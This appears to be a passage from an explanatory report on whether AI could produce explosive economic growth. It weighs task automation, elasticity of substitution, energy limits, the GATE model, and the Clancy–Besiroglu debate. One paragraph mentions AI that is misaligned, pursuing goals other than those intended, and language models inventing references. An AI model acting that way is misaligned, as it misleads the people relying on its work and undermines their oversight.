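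Erdil and Besiroglu say that a 100-fold rise in output would permit explosive growth if the transition took 20 years or less. At a constant rate, the rise would have to finish within 17.6 years for growth to reach 30% a year, because spreading it over 20 years gives 26%. Their land figures allow only a 67-fold rise, which would take 16 years at 30% a year. The claim still holds if growth is uneven during the transition, and more efficient use of land would allow output to rise further. But people will not build on all habitable land or cover the oceans with solar panels, so the practical limits are lower than these ratios.

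The speed of construction is a more immediate constraint on energy than sunlight is. At the 2026 figures, a digital worker uses about 360 watts, so a billion of them would need about 360 gigawatts. The world's AI data centers had a total capacity of only tens of gigawatts in late 2025.

A resource can also slow growth long before it runs out. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land or another fixed resource earns 5% of income. Productivity growth of 1% a year would produce output growth of about 1.5% today, when capital's share of income is about a third, and 20% once machines do all the work. Without any productivity growth, the expansion eventually fades, so the mechanism can work without new ideas only for a while. The decline is slow, though. If growth began at 40%, it would still be about 32% after the capital stock had risen 100-fold (a new calculation that ignores depreciation).

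This assumes that other inputs can replace the fixed resource fairly easily. Trammell and Korinek note that energy is much harder to replace over short periods than over long ones. This is a difficulty for a theory of very fast growth, because an economy that doubles every 2.6 years gives people little time to adapt. Trammell and Korinek still think a hard limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, because less than 5% of income goes to natural resources and that share is not rising noticeably.

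Limits from physical law, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, are much further away. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computers on Earth could in principle perform 10^40 operations a year, enough for 10^17 digital workers, or about ten million times the human population. If each worker also needed as much energy as a person uses now, there would still be room for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. They think it "very unlikely" that physical law will block explosive growth, which seems right for this century.

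### The GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines many of these constraints in one simulation. Erdil and Besiroglu helped write it, so it develops their argument rather than testing it independently. In the model, investment buys chips and research, which determine how much AI computing is available. That computing determines which tasks AI can do and how many digital workers there are, and part of the resulting output is reinvested. Expanding chips or other capital quickly costs more, and the model limits energy and waste heat. Users can add a fixed resource such as land.

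In the standard simulation in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do roughly 50–70%. Potlogea and Ho then add three obstacles: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers do not move to other tasks. With these obstacles, growth is 12% a year at 40% automation, but it still becomes explosive around full automation.

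The simulation's figures for growth and investment are more informative than its dates. In the standard simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. The optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Investor uncertainty and the gap between private and public benefits lower this to about 15%, still far above what companies spend. Potlogea and Ho take this shortfall partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that investors may see obstacles that the model leaves out. For instance, it doesn't separately model robots or the time businesses take to adopt new technology.

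## Unautomated tasks, slow adoption and regulation

The first two mechanisms assume that AI can do almost any job. For the third, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that people keep some of the work and consider how much output would rise as AI took over the rest. Even if this is only a level effect, a large and fast enough rise would produce at least one year of explosive growth.

### The gain from partial automation

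Suppose an economy needs many equally important tasks, with σ below 1. AI makes all but a share f of them abundant, and the people who used to do the automated tasks move to the others. Output then rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ), which is the same as (1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

Part of the gain comes from the automated tasks becoming so abundant that they no longer limit output, which multiplies output by (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)). The rest comes from workers moving to the remaining tasks. Each remaining task gets 1/f times as many workers, which multiplies output by a further 1/f.

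If f is 10% and σ is 0.5, abundance and the extra workers each raise output tenfold, for a 100-fold rise. If f is 25% and σ is 1/3, abundance doubles output and the extra workers quadruple it, for an 8-fold rise. At an even pace, growth reaches 30% a year only if the 100-fold rise happens within 17.6 years, or the 8-fold rise within 7.9 years. The table gives the same figures for other cases, and most of them are new calculations.

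| σ | 5% of tasks left | 10% left | 25% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 22,000-fold, 38 years | 2,200-fold, 29 years | 102-fold, 18 years |
| 0.5 | 400-fold, 23 years | 100-fold, 18 years | 16-fold, 11 years |
| 1/3 | 89-fold, 17 years | 32-fold, 13 years | 8-fold, 8 years |
| 0.3 | 72-fold, 16 years | 27-fold, 13 years | 7-fold, 8 years |
| 0.2 | 42-fold, 14 years | 18-fold, 11 years | 6-fold, 7 years |

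In response to the Baumol effect, Erdil and Besiroglu accept that unautomated tasks limit output, but argue that the limit is probably high enough to allow explosive growth before output reaches it.

The formula's main weakness is that it assumes unlimited AI work on the automated tasks. With f at 10% and σ at 0.5, ten times today's work on those tasks would raise output 10-fold, 100 times would raise it 53-fold, and 1,000 times would raise it 92-fold (calculated for this report). In a world of about 3.5 billion workers, 100 times today's work would take about 315 billion digital workers. At the 2026 figure of 360 watts each, they would need about 110 terawatts, more than five times the power the world now uses. If they worked around the clock, a quarter as many would be enough, but they would still need more power than the world now uses.

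Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware that existed when they wrote could run at most 100 million digital workers. The third mechanism therefore depends on the second to supply the workers. Erdil and Besiroglu also have little evidence about f, which has to include any task an AI could do only at a higher cost than a person. They call this third argument less robust than the other two.

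### Weak links

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that bottlenecks are strong. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such tasks weak links and expects them to slow any acceleration in growth, though not to rule it out.

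Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, quantify this for the American economy. They set σ at 0.3, just inside the range that Erdil and Besiroglu thought implausible (below 1/3). In one of their illustrations, AI does all cognitive work, which is worth a third of GDP, with unlimited productivity, and output rises by only 18%.

That figure leaves out the second part of the formula, because in that case the cognitive workers do no other work. If the freed inputs spread evenly over the other two-thirds of the economy, the gain is about 78%. That is probably too high at first, since an accountant can take up manual work but cannot replace a machine. If the freed workers double the manual workforce and the number of machines stays the same, the gain is about 48%. Both percentages are new calculations.

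Jones's published essay gives a similar example. In it, replacing all cognitive labor, assumed to be half of all inputs, raises GDP by 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The formula without job changes gives that result when σ is 0.2. With job changes, output would rise 2.4-fold.

The omission does not affect Jones and Tonetti's main results. Their historical accounting and simulations do let workers change tasks, and automation there raises labor's productivity by the same factor, (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)), as in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula. Jones and Tonetti disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu mainly about σ and how fast f will fall.

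### How low is σ?

Erdil and Besiroglu relied on a review by Michael Knoblach and colleagues, who estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in the United States at 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are an upper bound on σ. When wages rise, firms can automate more tasks, which makes capital look like a better substitute for labor than it is when the set of automated tasks stays fixed. They also cite a literature survey by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues, who favor an average of 0.3. The correction is fair, but it does not establish how far σ lies below the estimates.

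Their other evidence comes from computers. Payments to the owners of computing equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% of American business income in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power grew rapidly. The share should fall if σ is below 1, but the decline would fit a σ of 0.7 as well as one of 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti's history of automation allows a sharper test of σ. They estimate that people's share of tasks in American private business fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, or about 1.7% a year. With σ at 0.3, this alone would have raised labor productivity by 2.4% a year, close to the actual 2.3%. With σ at 0.7, it would have raised productivity by 5.7% a year, so something else must have lowered it by about 3% a year (a new calculation). That seems implausible, which favors a low σ.

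The test is reliable only if the task shares are accurate, and Jones and Tonetti got those shares by asking ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge when machines took over each one. If the true rate of automation was half the rate these shares imply, a σ of 0.7 would fit the record about as well as 0.3 does now.

A low σ doesn't necessarily rule out explosive growth. With 10% of tasks left unautomated, lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the gain from 100-fold to 27-fold, which would still be explosive if it happened within about 12 years.

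### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation speeds up research and research leads to more automation. In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, in which machines have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. Annual growth in income per person rises from 2% to only about 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration.

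Growth over the next 75 years is nearly the same whether AI eventually does every task or leaves 3% to people forever. After that, growth becomes explosive with full automation but falls to about 0.5% a year if the 3% remain.

The second simulation assumes that the whole economy follows the record of the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth must pass 30% before income becomes infinite, so this case meets Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, at least for the United States. Slides that Jones presented in May 2026, about a month after that version of the paper, raise the 2040 figure to 13%, which suggests these numbers are provisional.

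Much of the difference comes from a single number, Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself as the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and eventually settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth, if Φ is below 1. Φ is 2.06 in the computer case and 0.95 in the slow simulation. With population growth of 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies eventual growth of 19% a year, but the economy takes a very long time to get there. Because 0.95 is so close to the threshold, a modest error in the slow simulation's inputs could raise Φ above 1.

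Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that AI will behave like earlier machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that the model has one general stock of ideas, so researchers cannot concentrate on the tasks that hold the economy back. In the model, AI also cannot improve itself separately from other technology, and investors cannot build up a stock of digital workers. Coey does not build an alternative model and acknowledges that doing so would be the hard part.

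In some other models, automation can overcome the bottlenecks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve by gathering data. The spread of automation outweighs the Baumol effect even when σ is below 1, so capital's share of income keeps rising. Davidson and colleagues also find that growth can be explosive despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough.

The blog Bayesian Investor goes further and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, such as caring for a dementia patient overnight or running a kindergarten class. The blogger expects robots to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. After that, σ would no longer matter much, because any remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy. In Jones and Tonetti's own equations, growth also explodes once no human tasks remain. The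 2030 date is much harder to defend, since it rests on extrapolating from progress in software to physical work.

### Work that stays with people

Two of the nine objections are reasons why f might stay high. The first is that customers may want a human provider even when an AI would do the job better. Computers play better chess than any person, but spectators still pay to watch human champions, and many people might also prefer human therapists and teachers.

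Erdil and Besiroglu guess that this preference applies to 5–10% of current tasks and consider 0.7 a realistic σ for consumers. Output could then rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 or more. Even their pessimistic case, with 25% of tasks and a σ of 1/3, allows the 8-fold rise. They judge it "very unlikely" that the preference will block explosive growth. They also suggest that AI systems might one day own property and buy things without caring who made them.

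The large figures depend on the freed workers being useful in the remaining jobs. With f at 5%, 20 times as many people would provide human services, but customers would still have only 24 hours a day to use them. A 10,000-fold rise that depends on more therapy and live chess is hard to take literally, though the conclusion would hold with much smaller gains.

The second objection is that AI may be unreliable or misaligned, meaning that it does not pursue the goals people intend. If a language model invents references, someone has to check its work. People might also make AI systems less independent because they do not trust them, and work would then move only as fast as people make decisions. In both cases, some tasks stay with people even though AI has the skill to do them.

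Erdil and Besiroglu say that alignment problems could quite plausibly block explosive growth if they left 25% of tasks unautomated and σ were 1/3, but they still think this "unlikely" to happen. Unlike regulation, alignment problems could slow adoption without governments cooperating, because a company has its own reasons not to use a system that might ruin it. The formula also leaves out the harm AI could do. Jones points out that damage to one weak link can do great harm, for example if someone uses a powerful AI to hack the financial system, so the dangers of AI could arrive sooner than most of its benefits.

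### Slow automation

Even a huge economic gain may not be explosive if it takes long enough. A 10,000-fold rise over 80 years averages only 12% a year. Growth could be this slow if some tasks, perhaps those that need general-purpose robots, took far more computing power or data to automate than others.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that 80 years is implausible. In the largest gap they have seen proposed, AI that can do everything needs ten orders of magnitude more training computation than AI that noticeably affects the economy. They think developers would cross that gap in 30–40 years at the slowest. The 10,000-fold rise would then average 36% a year over 30 years or 26% over 40.

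They also expect growth to be uneven, because automating the last tasks brings the largest gains. With σ at 0.5, halving the number of tasks left to people always quadruples output. If AI automates 1% of the original tasks each year, the first halving takes 50 years and growth averages less than 3% a year. Going from 10% of tasks left to 5% takes only five years, with growth of 32% a year.

This depends on automation keeping up that pace as the remaining tasks get harder. If AI instead automates a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year, the final surge disappears and growth stays constant. American automation since 1950 is closer to this second pattern, at about 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year. Growth of 30% would require a rate of about 12% with σ at 0.5, or 17% with σ at 0.3 (a new calculation), which is about seven to ten times the rate since 1950.

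In their 2023 debate, *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy and Besiroglu disagreed mainly about whether it could. They defined explosive growth more strictly, as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. If AI could do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of such growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10–20%.

Clancy argued that automation has gone on for a century while growth has stayed at about 2% a year. If machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, the researchers they replace can move to the remaining tasks, which then have 1% more people. But new ideas also get harder to find, so each task needs 1% more work each year. The two changes cancel out, and growth stays the same. To raise growth, AI would have to automate tasks much faster or automate all of them.

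Besiroglu agreed and expected AI to do so. Earlier machines each took over a small part of production and forced companies to reorganize around them at great expense. One general AI system could take over many tasks at once. Earlier progress also depended on engineers' ingenuity, which is hard to scale, whereas investors can buy more computing power.

Clancy's best guess was that "a billion little bottlenecks" would slow AI down. A robot may have to learn a trade at the speed of a human apprentice, because the data arrive only that fast. Crops and clinical trials take time. Lawyers, plumbers and many others need licenses. Some AI work would also cancel out, as when rival advertisers use it against each other.

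Besiroglu replied that with a thousand times more research effort, people could launch many experimental rockets at once instead of waiting to learn from each failure, and could replace some experiments with simulations. Clancy found such replies speculative. He also expected a Baumol effect, in which explosive progress in industries without bottlenecks might simply make their products cheap.

Clancy is more convincing than Besiroglu about the past. Besiroglu has a good reason to expect a break from the past, but productivity figures do not yet show one. EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity* considers a rise in annual American productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2%, which AI may not have caused. Growth reached nearly 3% during the boom of 1995–2004.

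### Regulation

Governments could limit the size of training runs, ban AI from certain jobs, or use copyright law to restrict training data. A ban on unsupervised AI in hospitals or courts would again raise f. Erdil and Besiroglu think it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth, mainly because the rewards for allowing AI would be large. They expect rules on AI to be less like the regulation of nuclear power than like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. Like nuclear weapons, advanced AI could give a country a decisive military advantage, and no government would want to be without it.

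Erdil and Besiroglu's historical example is Britain's attempt to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s onward, smugglers often took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Britain gave up the policy in the 1840s. The example shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from spreading abroad. It is weak evidence about whether a country could restrict such a technology at home, because Britain never tried to stop its own factories from using the machines.

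They also argue that restrictions on training AI models will get harder to enforce as training becomes cheaper. In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu estimated that costs fall by about 60% a year, which would reduce the cost of a $100 million training run to about $10,000 in ten years. Hobbyists could then do what only the largest companies can do now, and governments would need extraordinary surveillance to stop them.

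Besides a cheap training run, explosive growth would require billions of digital workers and the chip factories, data centers and power stations to support them. These facilities are easy to find and need permits, so regulators who could not prevent the training of a powerful model might still prevent its use on that scale. They would have to do so in every large economy, though, since rapid growth in a few could raise the world growth rate.

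As of late 2026, governments are far from such a regime. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the largest models but does not cap training. The United States has no federal law that lets the government block a dangerous model, and no treaty limits AI training worldwide. For now, ordinary rules on licenses, drug approval and planning permission probably slow automation more than laws written for AI do.

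### Objections that stand or fall together

Erdil and Besiroglu rate five of the nine objections they consider "unlikely" to block explosive growth (10–33% each) and four "very unlikely" (1–10% each). If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them would block it would be between 9% and 57%, or about 27% using 20% and 5% as typical values (calculated for this report). These figures are mostly lower than their overall estimate that explosive growth is "about as likely as not" (33–66%).

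They defend the higher estimate by arguing that the objections are correlated. Human-made services, unreliable AI and bans on particular jobs would all do little to slow growth if σ is high, but more if it is low. Several objections also depend on how useful large amounts of intelligence turn out to be. If the usefulness is modest, companies will invest less in automation, governments will give up less by regulating AI, and alignment problems may take longer to solve. Because the obstacles tend to occur together, the chance that none occurs is higher than if they were independent.

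Clancy noted that Besiroglu's answers on experiments, regulation and politics all assumed very powerful AI, so they would all be weaker if AI proved less powerful than Besiroglu expected.
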